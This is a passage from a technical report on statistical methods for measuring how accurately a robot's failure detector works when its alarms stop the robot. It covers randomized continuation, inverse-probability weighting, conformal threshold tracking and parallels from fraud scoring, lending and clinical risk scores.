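Payment companies have the same problem as robot operators, because nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates a fraud detector that retrains on labels distorted by its own blocking. The detector's operators believe it flags 5% of legitimate payments, but the true rate is much higher.

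Manapat describes what amounts to randomized continuation. The system blocks payments with a fraud score above 50 but lets 5% of them through at random and counts each of those 20 times. In an invented example with a million payments, 100,000 score above 50. Of the 5,000 let through, 4,000 are fraudulent, which implies 80,000 fraudulent payments among those scoring above 50. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

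Manapat improves on the flat 5% by lowering the probability of letting a payment through as its score rises. The company learns most from payments near the threshold, and it avoids letting through those that are almost certainly fraudulent. A risk team might agree on a monthly budget for fraud permitted on purpose and use this curve to allocate it. The first attempt to track precision and recall this way gave unstable estimates. A payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

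Lenders have also approved some applicants at random. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) describes an experiment with a bank near Manila that scored applicants for small loans from 0 to 100. The bank rejected everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. In between, software approved applicants at random, with a 60% chance for scores of 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores of 46 to 59. The main aim was to measure what loans do for borrowers, but the bank also used the results to revise its scoring. It still could not learn whether the 166 applicants below 31 would have repaid, because it rejected them all.

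The loan officers didn't know that some approvals were random, so they couldn't treat those applicants differently. But 351 of the 1,272 approved applicants never received a loan, either because an officer's later checks found a discrepancy or because the applicant dropped out, so chance alone didn't decide whose repayment the bank could see. The research network J-PAL describes a similar plan at another Philippine bank, where a credit committee can still refuse a randomly chosen applicant for reasons outside the score, such as a criminal record. Likewise, if an operator steps in after a flagged robot has been randomly allowed to continue, chance alone no longer decides which outcomes are seen.

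The German lender Kreditech went further and granted 1,967 loans without any scoring. The default rate on those loans was 1.7 times the rate on loans that had passed the usual screening, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Samples like this may be valuable mainly for evaluation. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found that guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid improved credit models only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising.

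### The one test on robot data

The only test of randomized continuation on robot data so far appears to be a check in an appendix to the November 2026 paper by Jadhav and colleagues. Their detector keeps learning after deployment. After each rollout, it refits the last layer of a small network using that rollout's outcome. They test it on simulated tasks in which the lighting, the objects, the camera position or the wear on the robot changes without notice.

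For this check, they simulated a robot that stops at half of its alarms. Each rollout continued past its first alarm with probability 0.5. Otherwise they treated it as stopped and withheld its outcome from the learner. Continued rollouts counted twice in one version and once in the other. They used the AUC to measure how well the detector's peak scores ranked failing rollouts above successful ones on the same task. The table shows the change in AUC compared with a detector that received every outcome.

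| Simulated tasks | Weighted by 2 | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | −0.019 | −0.004 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Nine spatial tasks with seven kinds of disturbance | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| The nine spatial tasks, new starting scenes | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| The nine spatial tasks, a different policy | −0.005 | +0.004 |

Losing half of the flagged outcomes made almost no difference. The check used only one random initialization of the learner, and Jadhav and colleagues note that single-run results can differ from their three-run averages by up to about 0.03. That is larger than every number in the table, so the check can't show whether weighting helps or hurts.

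Weighting may matter little here, because whether a rollout stops depends on a score that the detector computes from features the learner already has. If the model has the right form, the missing rollouts make its estimates noisier but don't bias them, and weights add more noise. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, reach a similar conclusion for insurers, who usually investigate only the most suspicious claims. They argue that this selection can keep a model from ever learning the right answer and propose choosing some claims at random, but they also show that the insurer can then fit the model as if all the investigated claims were a random sample. This argument applies only to fitting a model. Recall is counted over all rollouts, so it would still be wrong without weights.

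When Jadhav and colleagues randomly deleted half of all outcomes, the AUC changed by between −0.022 and +0.003 in simulation but fell by 0.060 on recordings of real robots, which had far fewer outcomes to learn from. They didn't run the stopping check on the real recordings. Flipping a fifth of the outcomes was worse than deleting half of them on all five sets of simulated tasks, which suggests that engineers should leave a stopped rollout out of the training data rather than guess its label.

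The test also used recorded rollouts, so no robot actually stopped or continued, and nothing measured the damage that continuing would have caused. It had no condition in which every alarm stopped the robot, so it can't show how much letting a random half of the flagged robots continue helped. The test hid outcomes only from the learner, so the threshold still moved after every success, including successes in rollouts that the learner treated as stopped.

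That last limit hides the problem described in the previous section. The threshold rises after a false alarm and falls after a quiet success. If half of the false alarms went unrecorded and the rest were not weighted to compensate, the rises and falls would balance when $0.5 \times 0.9 \times F = 0.1 \times (1-F)$, where $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The rate would settle at about 18% instead of the 10% target.

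Jadhav and colleagues update the threshold only after successes because updating it after every rollout suppressed most of the correct alarms along with the false ones. With the success-only rule, the false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% on every set of simulated tasks. It stayed at 10–12% in the first 20 rollouts after a change, but rose to 19–37% when lighting and objects changed together. There is no comparable figure for real robots, because five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold. Under this rule, only 9 of the 25 randomly continued rollouts in the running example would help to set the threshold. The other 16 would fail and contribute only to the estimates of precision and recall.

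### The safety objection

Letting a flagged robot continue risks the failure that the detector predicted, and in the running example the prediction is right 64% of the time. Some failures are dangerous. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a monitor whose alarm stops a robot arm and locks its joints with brakes. With the monitor and the stop switched off, 83 of 180 faulty rollouts left the region defined as safe. If a person were within reach of the arm, no value of $e$ above zero would be acceptable.

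The objection is familiar in medicine, where the equivalent of letting a flagged robot continue is withholding a warning from a doctor. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose that hospitals keep a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score, so that the score can be updated using outcomes it hasn't influenced. They admit that this looks ethically doubtful, but argue that it confines the harm to a small group, whereas without such a group the score becomes less accurate for everyone. They also accept that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital has to use a less accurate one.

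The comparison makes letting a flagged robot continue look a little safer than it is. A patient without a score still gets ordinary care, while a robot that keeps running after an alarm may have nobody watching it. The experiment therefore needs a way to make continuing safe enough.

**Silent running before launch.** Before relying on the detector, engineers can run it with its alarms recorded but ignored, which is randomized continuation with $e = 1$ for a limited time. Hospitals do this regularly. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted how long each of 1,052 admissions would last. The staff couldn't see the predictions, and after six months the researchers compared them with what had happened. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*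 notes that silent running also shows how many alerts to expect, which helps a hospital judge whether staff could cope with them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field, reports that researchers describe such trials in widely different ways and that there is no formal guidance on running them.

In the running example, about 2,800 silent rollouts would give the 354 flagged outcomes needed for a 5-point margin. They would include the same number of flagged failures, 227, but the engineers could choose where those failures happened, such as in an empty test area with unbreakable objects. Where no failure in use is tolerable, engineers can use recordings instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* used recordings with ten failures of each kind for every real-robot task, and streamed them to its detector to measure how quickly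 it raised alarms.

A silent run describes only the conditions in which it took place, so a new towel can make its estimate worthless, as the towel-folding tests showed. A hidden alarm can also raise questions of consent. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that a silent trial may leave patients without a warning that could have helped them. The same could happen to bystanders around a robot, so the silent period should take place away from them.

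**Tasks where failure does little harm.** Many flagged robots would at worst lose time if they continued, and stopping them has drawbacks too. In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, where every failure was a timeout, a monitor caught 88% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have saved time only if the false-alarm rate was below about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%. In such a setting, letting flagged robots continue takes less time on average than stopping them.

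An active response can do more harm than a halt. *MOON* (2026) studies simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings and clear their stored history at an alarm. On one benchmark, this rescued 29% of the flagged runs that would have failed but caused half of those that would have succeeded to fail. In the running example, such a response would rescue about 23 of the 80 failing rollouts and cause about 22 of the 45 successful ones to fail, so the number of successes would barely change. Whether an alarm is worth responding to can therefore depend on its precision, which cannot be measured if the robot stops at every alarm. Randomized continuation also allows a direct comparison between flagged rollouts that stop and those that continue, because the two groups differ only by chance.

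A flagged robot can keep running after the alarm if a second, stricter limit will still stop it, such as a limit on contact force or on distance to a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that every monitored condition should have a required response and a deadline, because detecting a problem is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. The hard limit has to act before that deadline. It should also apply to rollouts without an alarm, since some dangerous ones never trigger one.

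A hard stop censors the outcome again. Suppose it ends 6 of the 25 continued rollouts, and 5 of those 6 would have failed. Of the 19 that finish, 11 fail, so the apparent precision is 58%, while the true precision among the 25 is 64%. Without knowing how the 6 stopped rollouts would have ended, we can only say that between 11 and 17 of the 25 would have failed, or 44% to 68%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is much narrower than the one without continuation, but weights based on $e$ alone won't narrow it further, because the hard stop tends to end the rollouts that are going worst.

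Engineers can avoid the gap by redefining failure to include reaching the hard limit, whether or not the robot would have recovered. All 25 outcomes are then visible, and 17 of them are failures. This definition makes sense for a limit that the robot should never reach, but less sense when a nervous operator presses a stop button.

### How long to keep paying for outcomes

Wei analyses when a decision-maker should stop accepting cases just to learn their outcomes, in a simple model where all cases look alike. Accepting a case gives a reward of $1-c$ if it succeeds and $-c$ if it fails, and rejecting it gives 0. For a robot, accepting means letting a flagged rollout continue. If a failure does four times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, $c$ is 0.8, and continuing is better than stopping only when more than 80% of flagged rollouts would succeed. In the running example only 36% would, so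 an engineer who knew this would always stop them.

An engineer who doesn't know the success rate of flagged rollouts has a reason to let some continue, because a run of successes could show that most alarms are false and spare the robot many needless stops later. When near-term rewards count for more than distant ones, Wei proves that the best policy continues every flagged rollout as long as the estimated success rate stays above a threshold, which starts below $c$ and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, the policy stops at every alarm from then on. This policy never needs to randomize, and it closely resembles silent running followed by automatic stops.

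The result changes if the decision-maker cares about the average reward over an unlimited future. Any finite loss of reward from learning then becomes negligible, and the best policy always has some chance of accepting a case.

Wei's model also assumes that the success rate never changes. After the policy has stopped for good, the robot could become far better or worse at the task and no outcome would reveal it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume instead that risks drift and the score needs regular updates. They prove that the total cost grows at least in proportion to the population $N$ without a group of patients outside the score's influence, but can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ with one.

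A larger group leaves more patients without a score but makes the next score more accurate, and the best size balances the two. In a worked example for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the best size was about 10,300 of the 400,000 pregnancies between updates, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases. The expected number of cases changes little near the best size and rises faster below it than above, so it is safer to err on the large side.

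Robots should need a smaller group than this, because rollouts without an alarm finish anyway and only the flagged ones have to be stopped or continued at random. Under the assumptions of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the best group size grows as the square root of $N$. If the same were true of robots, a fleet that grew a hundredfold would need to continue only ten times as many flagged rollouts, and $e$ could fall to a tenth of its value.

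## Reweighting logged data to estimate accuracy and reset the threshold

Once some flagged rollouts have finished and the software has logged each one's probability of finishing, engineers can grade their current detector. They can also estimate how a different threshold or detector would have done on the same rollouts. Statisticians call this off-policy estimation because the data come from one decision rule and are used to evaluate another. Here, the data come from the stopping rule, which lets a rollout finish with probability 1 if its score stays below the threshold and with probability $e$ if it sets off an alarm.

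### Judging a threshold the robot has never used

Suppose the threshold in the running example is 0.6, and a flagged rollout continues with probability 0.2. Of the 125 flagged rollouts, 25 continued, and 16 of those failed. To evaluate a threshold of 0.8, engineers look at the 14 of those 25 that went on to reach that score, of which 12 failed. Each counts as five flagged rollouts because the continuation probability is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.8 would give about 60 true alarms and 10 false ones. Recall would be 60%, the false-alarm rate 1.1% and precision 86%. Randomly selecting which rollouts continue is enough to give the recall estimate a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

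The continued rollouts also help estimate how much a lower threshold would raise recall. Of the unflagged rollouts, 40 had scores high enough to set off an alarm at the lower threshold, and 10 of those failed. When the number of true alarms at the current threshold was unknown, the gain in recall could have been anywhere from 7 to 50 points. With an estimate of 80 true alarms, the gain is 10 points.

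For any new rule, let $A_i$ be 1 if it would raise an alarm on rollout $i$ when the robot runs to the end, let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the rollout finished, and let $e_i$ be its probability of finishing. Then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\sum_i \xi_i A_i Y_i / e_i}{\sum_i \xi_i Y_i / e_i}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} \approx \frac{\sum_i \xi_i A_i (1-Y_i) / e_i}{\sum_i \xi_i (1-Y_i) / e_i}.$$

The weights depend only on the rule in force when the rollout ran. If engineers changed the threshold or $e$ partway through the log, each rollout keeps the probability it had at the time.

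A comparison of two detectors depends only on the rollouts where they disagree. Suppose a new detector never flags 4 of the 25 continued rollouts, 3 of those 4 succeeded, and the detectors agree everywhere else. The new detector would then avoid about 15 false alarms and miss about 5 more failures per 1,000 rollouts. That is 10 fewer errors, with a standard error of about 9, so four disagreements aren't enough to choose the new detector.

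Weighting gives the right answer only under certain conditions. A random draw by the software satisfies the two introduced earlier, exchangeability and positivity. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) adds a third, consistency. The paper studies child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate and a risk score should predict what happens without an investigation. Consistency requires, among other things, that treating one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. A random draw doesn't guarantee this, because a robot that empties a bin without a reset starts each rollout in the scene the last one left. If a continued rollout wedges a block in the corner, the next may fail because of it. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the scene after each flagged rollout, or by treating everything between two resets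 as one unit.

### Adding guesses about the stopped rollouts

Statisticians call the guess-based estimator from the previous section doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the guesses $g_i$ or the continuation probabilities are right. If engineers use $\hat e_i$ when the true probability is $e_i$, and the rollout's true chance of failing is $q_i$, the average error per alarm is

$$\frac{(g_i - q_i)(\hat e_i - e_i)}{\hat e_i}.$$

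The doubly robust estimate multiplies the error in the logged probability by the error in the guessed failure probability, so its own error is small when either is small. Suppose a software fault makes the log record a 0.25 probability of letting a flagged robot continue when the true probability is 0.2. Plain weighting multiplies the 16 failures by 4 and gives 64 true alarms instead of 80. With a guessed failure probability of 0.6 for every alarm, the doubly robust estimate is $125 \times 0.6 + 4 \times (16 - 25 \times 0.6) = 79$.

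When the software makes the draw and logs it correctly, $e$ is known, and the guesses $g$ only reduce random error. They matter more when a person influenced which rollouts finished and engineers have to estimate $e$ from the log. To judge a higher threshold, $g$ must be the chance that both the score would have passed that threshold and the rollout would have failed. The guesses could come from a simulator that replays the moment of the alarm, for example.

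### When every alarm stops the robot

If $e$ is 0, no flagged rollout finishes, so there are no outcomes to weight. The doubly robust formula still seems to give an answer, but it has no corrections to apply and only adds up the guesses. An engineer who guesses a 0.3 chance of failure for every alarm gets 38 true alarms, one who guesses 0.9 gets 113, and the log can't be used to tell which is closer. Entering a small made-up value for $e$ doesn't help, because there are still no outcomes to divide by it.

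*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) addresses the same problem for programs that decline to label an input when they are unsure. In one example, the free version of an image-labelling service withholds its answers on some images, and a customer wants to know how accurate the paid version, which always answers, would be. If the free version uses a fixed rule to decide which answers to withhold, the customer can't estimate this, because the hidden labels could be arbitrarily bad. If it withholds each answer with a probability below 1, the customer can estimate the paid version's accuracy from the visible answers.

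Choe and colleagues show that exchangeability is guaranteed in their setting, as it is for automatic stops, because a classifier without access to a test image's correct label can't use that label to decide whether to abstain. Someone has to ensure positivity, though, and they suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy that requires it.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues suggest that hospitals and hotlines take the easier option of leaving out cases whose treatment is nearly certain. This makes sense for a hotline, where staff don't need a score to decide on the obvious calls. But if a robot always stops when flagged, leaving out such cases would remove every alarm from the evaluation.

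### When a person stops the robot for unrecorded reasons

Operators may stop a robot for reasons the log doesn't record. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) addresses the similar problem of comparing an existing decision-maker, who acts partly on unrecorded information, with a proposed algorithm that has only the recorded data. For robots, the existing decision-maker is the operator, and the algorithm is the detector that engineers want to evaluate.

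Small differences in how an operator reacts can add up over a rollout. Suppose an operator watches the flagged rollouts that continue, each of which would last another 30 seconds. Each second, reacting to a wobble that the log doesn't capture, the operator intervenes in 2% of the remaining rollouts that would succeed and 4% of those that would fail. By the end, 55% of the successes have finished but only 29% of the failures, so failures make up 49% of finished rollouts when the true precision is 64%. Dividing the counts of finished failures and successes by 0.38, the overall fraction of continued rollouts that finished, scales both equally and leaves the precision at 49%.

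Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) found this pattern more generally in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. When unrecorded information can affect every decision in a sequence, even a small effect at each step can badly bias the estimate. Their worst-case ranges are useful when unrecorded information affects mainly one decision, as they illustrate with simulated treatment of sepsis and of autistic children.

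Engineers could give the operator a single veto at the moment of the alarm, before the software randomly decides whether to stop the robot. If the operator vetoes 20 of the 125 alarms and the software decides the other 105, the rollouts it lets continue still give a fair estimate for those 105. Suppose the weighted estimate is 64 true alarms among them. Nobody knows how many of the 20 vetoed rollouts would have failed, so the total is between 64 and 84, and precision is between 51% and 67%. Operators would still need an emergency stop for real danger, but engineers could log each use separately and widen the range accordingly.

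Differences between operators can also help estimate the failure rate. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which cases get a label but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose each continued rollout is randomly assigned to one of two operators. The strict operator lets 40 of every 100 rollouts finish, and 20 of those fail. The patient one lets 80 of every 100 finish, and 46 of those fail. Between 46% and 66% of the rollouts would therefore have failed if none had been interrupted. The upper bound counts all 20 that the patient operator interrupted as failures.

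For two operators, the formula for an exact answer reduces to the difference in observed failures divided by the difference in finished rollouts:

$$\frac{0.46 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.65.$$

This is the failure rate of the rollouts that only the patient operator would let finish. It equals the failure rate of all the continued rollouts if the difference in leniency is unrelated to the risk of failure. That is unlikely here, since two operators probably agree about the hopeless and easy cases and differ about those in between. Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumptions behind the exact answer too strong for many uses, and derive ranges for the answer when those assumptions fail.

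### Recalibrating with weights

Weighting also stops the threshold from drifting down. With randomized continuation, the log contains 855 quiet successes with a weight of 1 and 9 continued successes with a weight of 5. The weights sum to 900, the number of rollouts that would have succeeded without any stops. The 9 continued successes have the highest peak scores, and their combined weight is 45, or 5% of the total. The 95% quantile therefore falls between the two groups, where the threshold already was.

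Without the weights, the log has 864 successes, and the top 5% are the 9 continued ones and about 34 quiet ones. A threshold that flags these also flags the 36 false alarms that ended in a stop, so the false-alarm rate rises to 8.8%. Repeated recalibration would raise it to about 21%. At that rate, the continued successes make up 5% of the successes in the log, so the threshold stops moving.

The weighted threshold isn't exact either, because the number of continued successes varies. On average 9 of the 45 false alarms continue, but 6 or 12 would not be unusual. If 6 continue, recalibration lowers the threshold and gives a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, while if 12 continue, it raises the threshold and gives a little under 4%. These errors don't accumulate, because each new log, once weighted, represents all would-be successes regardless of the threshold used to collect it. Engineers can also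 pool several logs, provided each rollout keeps its own weight.

A finite-sample guarantee requires one more step, which corresponds to the $n+1$ in the ordinary recipe. The calculation must also include the new rollout, which would have a weight of 5 if it succeeded and set off an alarm. The total weight becomes 905, and 5% of it is 45.25. Subtracting 5 for the new rollout leaves 40.25, which allows only 8 of the continued successes above the threshold instead of 9. The threshold therefore rises slightly, to the lowest peak among those nine.

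If operators influenced which rollouts finished, engineers have to model each rollout's probability of finishing. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) describes a method that fits several candidate models, then weights the observed calibration scores to balance all the models' predictions at once. Such methods generally need only one candidate to be right, but none will be if operators acted on information that isn't in the log.

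### Conformal methods for partly visible labels

Several recent methods continuously reset a threshold while some labels are missing. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) introduce intermittent quantile tracking in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. This method adjusts a robot's estimate of its own uncertainty whenever a person shows it what to do. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) adjust the threshold at which a classifier hands an unfamiliar image to an expert. In semi-bandit conformal prediction, mentioned earlier, a program proposes a set of answers and receives the right one only if the set contains it. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) present propensity-weighted online conformal prediction in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*. Their method covers systems that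 choose between actions and observe only the result of the one they took.

These methods differ in which labels they can see.

| Setting | Cases the system flags or doubts | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that always stops | Hidden | Visible |
| Robot with randomized continuation | Visible with probability $e$ | Visible |
| Intermittent quantile tracking, in the robot tests | Visible | Visible with probability 0.2 |
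| Expert feedback on unfamiliar images | Visible | Visible with probability $p$ |
| Semi-bandit prediction | Hidden, but known to be outside the set | Visible |
| Propensity-weighted prediction | Visible if the system took that action | The same |

**Asking for help.** Zhao and colleagues train a robot by imitation and then let it work with an expert nearby. The robot puts an interval around each movement it plans, meant to contain the movement the expert would make. When the interval is wide, the robot asks the expert to take control, and the expert's movement becomes the label. If $q_t$ is the current width setting, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the expert's movement and 0 if not, and $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if the expert gave a label, the update is

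$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of getting a label at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With no label, the setting stays as it is. A miss widens the interval, and a hit narrows it a little. Dividing by $p_t$ gives more weight to labels that were less likely to be obtained.

With a constant step size, scores between 0 and $B$, and a label probability of at least $p$, Zhao and colleagues guarantee that the miss rate over $T$ steps is within $(B + \gamma/p)/(\gamma T)$ of $\alpha$ for every sequence of data. But their proof averages over the random draws that decide which labels appear, so the limit applies to the expected miss rate, and a single run can do worse. If no label appears, the interval never changes, however often it misses. The proof also requires that, given the robot's inputs, whether a label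 appears does not depend on what the label is. An expert who steps in because the robot is about to make a mistake breaks this condition.

In the experiments, the condition held by design because the simulated expert stepped in at random 20% of the time, and the real arm's interface prompted the person for input at the same rate. The simulated robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to preferring a different goal in the sixth of 15 rounds. The share of time under expert control immediately rose from about 20% to 60%, compared with about 30% for a method based on disagreement within an ensemble. The interval's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled near 0.2, compared with a peak of 1.0 and a final rate near 0.4 for the ensemble. The real arm wiped a line off a whiteboard, and the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The robot then asked for more help and learned a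 clearer zigzag than robots using two of the comparison methods.

In tests on stock prices with 10% of the labels visible, dividing by $p_t$ brought coverage closer to the 90% target when the step size was small. When the step size was large, it made the intervals much wider and left coverage about the same.

**Expert feedback on unfamiliar images.** Vishwakarma and colleagues consider a program that reads brain scans and should pass unfamiliar ones to a doctor. The doctor labels every flagged scan and labels each unflagged scan with probability $p$. Each labelled scan that wasn't flagged counts $1/p$ times. Their "false positive" is an unfamiliar scan that the program treats as ordinary, which this report calls a miss. Their method therefore controls recall, which conformal calibration on successes cannot do. Once the program has received enough unfamiliar scans, the miss rate stays below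 the target at all times with high probability, as long as the mix of scans doesn't change. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) extend this work by also retraining the score. They keep a similar guarantee by calibrating each new score only on scans that arrived after it was trained.

The estimate works the same way with the two sides exchanged. For a robot with randomized continuation, each missed failure counts once and each continued true alarm counts $1/e$ times. The price is higher, however, because the robot's sampled cases are the ones the detector catches, which should be the majority of failures. The width of the safety margin that Vishwakarma and colleagues add to the estimate grows roughly with the square root of

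$$c = 1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{p^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of known cases that came from random sampling. Suppose a program flags 80 of 100 unfamiliar scans and samples 4 of the other 20 with $p = 0.2$. Then $\beta$ is 4/84, and the margin is about 1.5 times as wide as with no sampling. In the running example, 16 of the 36 known failures come from continued rollouts, and the margin is 3.4 times as wide.

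In the same example, the 4 sampled scans represent 20 misses. Yamada and colleagues divide those 20 by the sum of the weights, 100, which gives the correct miss rate of 20%. Dividing by the 84 unfamiliar scans that the doctor identified would give 24%, which is too high.

The starting point is harder to transfer to a robot that stops when flagged. The scan reader begins by sending every scan to the doctor, which is its safest setting and also produces the most labels, and it sends fewer as the evidence builds up. The robot gets the most labels when it never stops, which is its least safe setting. Zhao and colleagues' robots, like the scan reader, get labels by being cautious, because asking for help produces a label.

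Semi-bandit prediction comes closest to stopping a robot in one respect, because the system loses the details of exactly the cases that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* gives the example of a search program that returns every document scoring above a threshold. If the right document is missing, the user reports this, but the program never receives that document's score and uses the threshold in its place. This substitution doesn't change the quantile, which depends only on how many right answers score below the threshold, not on how far below they are.

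The program also starts by returning everything and only ever raises its threshold, keeping a safety margin for sampling error. With a planned run of 10,000 queries and a 90% coverage target, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(10{,}000)/t}$ after $t$ queries, and the threshold can't move until the margin falls to 0.1, at about query 920. The method assumes that the kind of queries doesn't change over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops that assumption by treating each candidate threshold as a separate option and learning which does best. It also learns more from each miss, since a set that misses the right answer at one threshold would also miss it at any stricter one.

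Suppose the engineer knew that exactly 45 of the 125 stopped rollouts would have succeeded, but not what their later scores would have been. The same trick would work, because the engineer could enter those 45 successes at the old threshold alongside the 855 quiet ones, and the 95% quantile would be the old threshold. For recalibration at a stop, missing outcomes are therefore a much more serious problem than missing scores. In a search program, every hidden score belongs to a right answer, but a stopped rollout might have succeeded or failed, and only the successes should count.

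Even the weakest feedback in this literature reveals more than stopping a robot does. In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) consider a ride-hailing company that notifies a group of drivers and learns only whether one of them took the ride. The company doesn't learn who else would have accepted, but it does learn whether each decision succeeded.

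The method of Qiao and colleagues best fits randomized continuation, where "continue" is the action whose results are often missing. It aims to give each action a prediction range that contains the action's result 90% of the time, including the times when the system did something else. Standard online methods, which keep adjusting to observed results, reach 90% on the actions taken but can still miss this target badly.

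The reason is that the system picks an action more often in some situations than in others. Take two equally common situations. In the calm one, the system chooses action A three times in four. In the other, A's results vary twice as much, and the system chooses it one time in four. A range that covers 90% of A's logged results mostly reflects the calm situation. It would cover only about 84% if the system always chose A. Qiao and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that any method that accurately tracks the logged results of each action can have an error of at least

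$$c\,\rho - L\,\varepsilon_T.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much the results of the actions differ, $\varepsilon_T$ measures how closely the method follows the logged data over $T$ rounds, and $c$ and $L$ are constants. More data shrinks $\varepsilon_T$ but does not change $c\,\rho$, so the method gets closer to the wrong answer. In an experiment where the rarest action had a probability of 0.001, a standard method's nominal 90% range covered about 42% of that action's results.

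Their correction replaces the usual miss signal with a weighted one. If the system takes an action it had probability $\pi$ of choosing and the result falls outside the range, the signal is $1/\pi$. Otherwise it is 0. Averaged over the system's random choices, this signal equals the true chance of a miss. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T\pi_{\min}}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any action. They prove that no method with usable ranges can improve on this rate in the worst case. The error after 10,000 rounds with $\pi_{\min} = 0.01$ is therefore roughly the same as after 100 rounds in which every result is visible.

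In a simulation with two actions, the weighted method reduced the coverage error from about 0.25 to 0.017. When the researchers supplied wrong probabilities, treating all actions as equally likely, the error returned to 0.25, the same as with no correction. A doubly robust version kept the error at 0.03. On data from a Japanese fashion retailer, the standard method already had an error of only about 0.025, so weighting brought little or no gain. On one of the two retail data sets, wrong probabilities raised the weighted method's error from 0.027 to 0.228. A robotics team with doubtful records of who let which rollout continue could therefore do worse by weighting its data than by leaving it unweighted.

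Qiao and colleagues also limit their results to single decisions, which is another reason to draw only once per rollout.

### An online rule for a robot that sometimes continues

The update of Zhao and colleagues carries over to the robot with the two sides exchanged. The earlier rule, which Jadhav and colleagues use, moves the threshold after every success. With randomized continuation it becomes

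$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\eta}{e_i}\,\big(\mathbf{1}[M > \tau] - \alpha\big)$$

after each success that the robot finished alone, where $e_i$ is 1 for a quiet rollout and $e$ for one that continued past an alarm. The signal of Qiao and colleagues would be less suitable, because in its original form it lowers the threshold after every round in which it sees no miss, including rounds where the stopped rollout would have failed.

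With $\eta = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, a quiet success lowers the threshold by 0.005 and a continued false alarm raises it by 0.225. Suppose 10 of every 100 would-be successes set off an alarm. The 90 quiet ones lower the threshold by 0.45 in total, and the 2 false alarms that continue raise it by 0.45. The false-alarm rate therefore settles at the 10% target. Without the weights, it would settle at about 36%.

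A jump of 0.225 is more than a fifth of the score range, and the detector would stay too lenient for up to 45 successes afterwards. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces the jump to 0.045, the same as when every outcome is visible, but it weakens the guarantee. After $N$ would-be successes, the expected false-alarm rate is within $(1+\eta/e)/(\eta N)$ of the target. This bound is $105/N$ with the smaller step, compared with $21/N$ for the original rule, so a robot that continues past one alarm in five needs about five times as many successes for the same guarantee. If conditions change faster than that, the threshold will lag.

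## Asking people whether the robot would have failed

When every alarm stops the robot, engineers have no outcomes to weight, but they can ask a person how the rollout would have ended. Some teams instead treat a person's takeover as the answer. Others ask for a verdict at the alarm or show the recording to reviewers afterwards. Each method gives a person's opinion about $Y(\text{continue})$, so engineers need to know how often that person is wrong.

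### Takeovers as labels

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) trains a failure detector without waiting for the robot to fail. In the first round of deployment, a person watches the robot constantly and takes over when something looks wrong. The states just before each takeover are labeled "failure", the states under human control "intervention", and all others "normal". A classifier learns to predict these labels.

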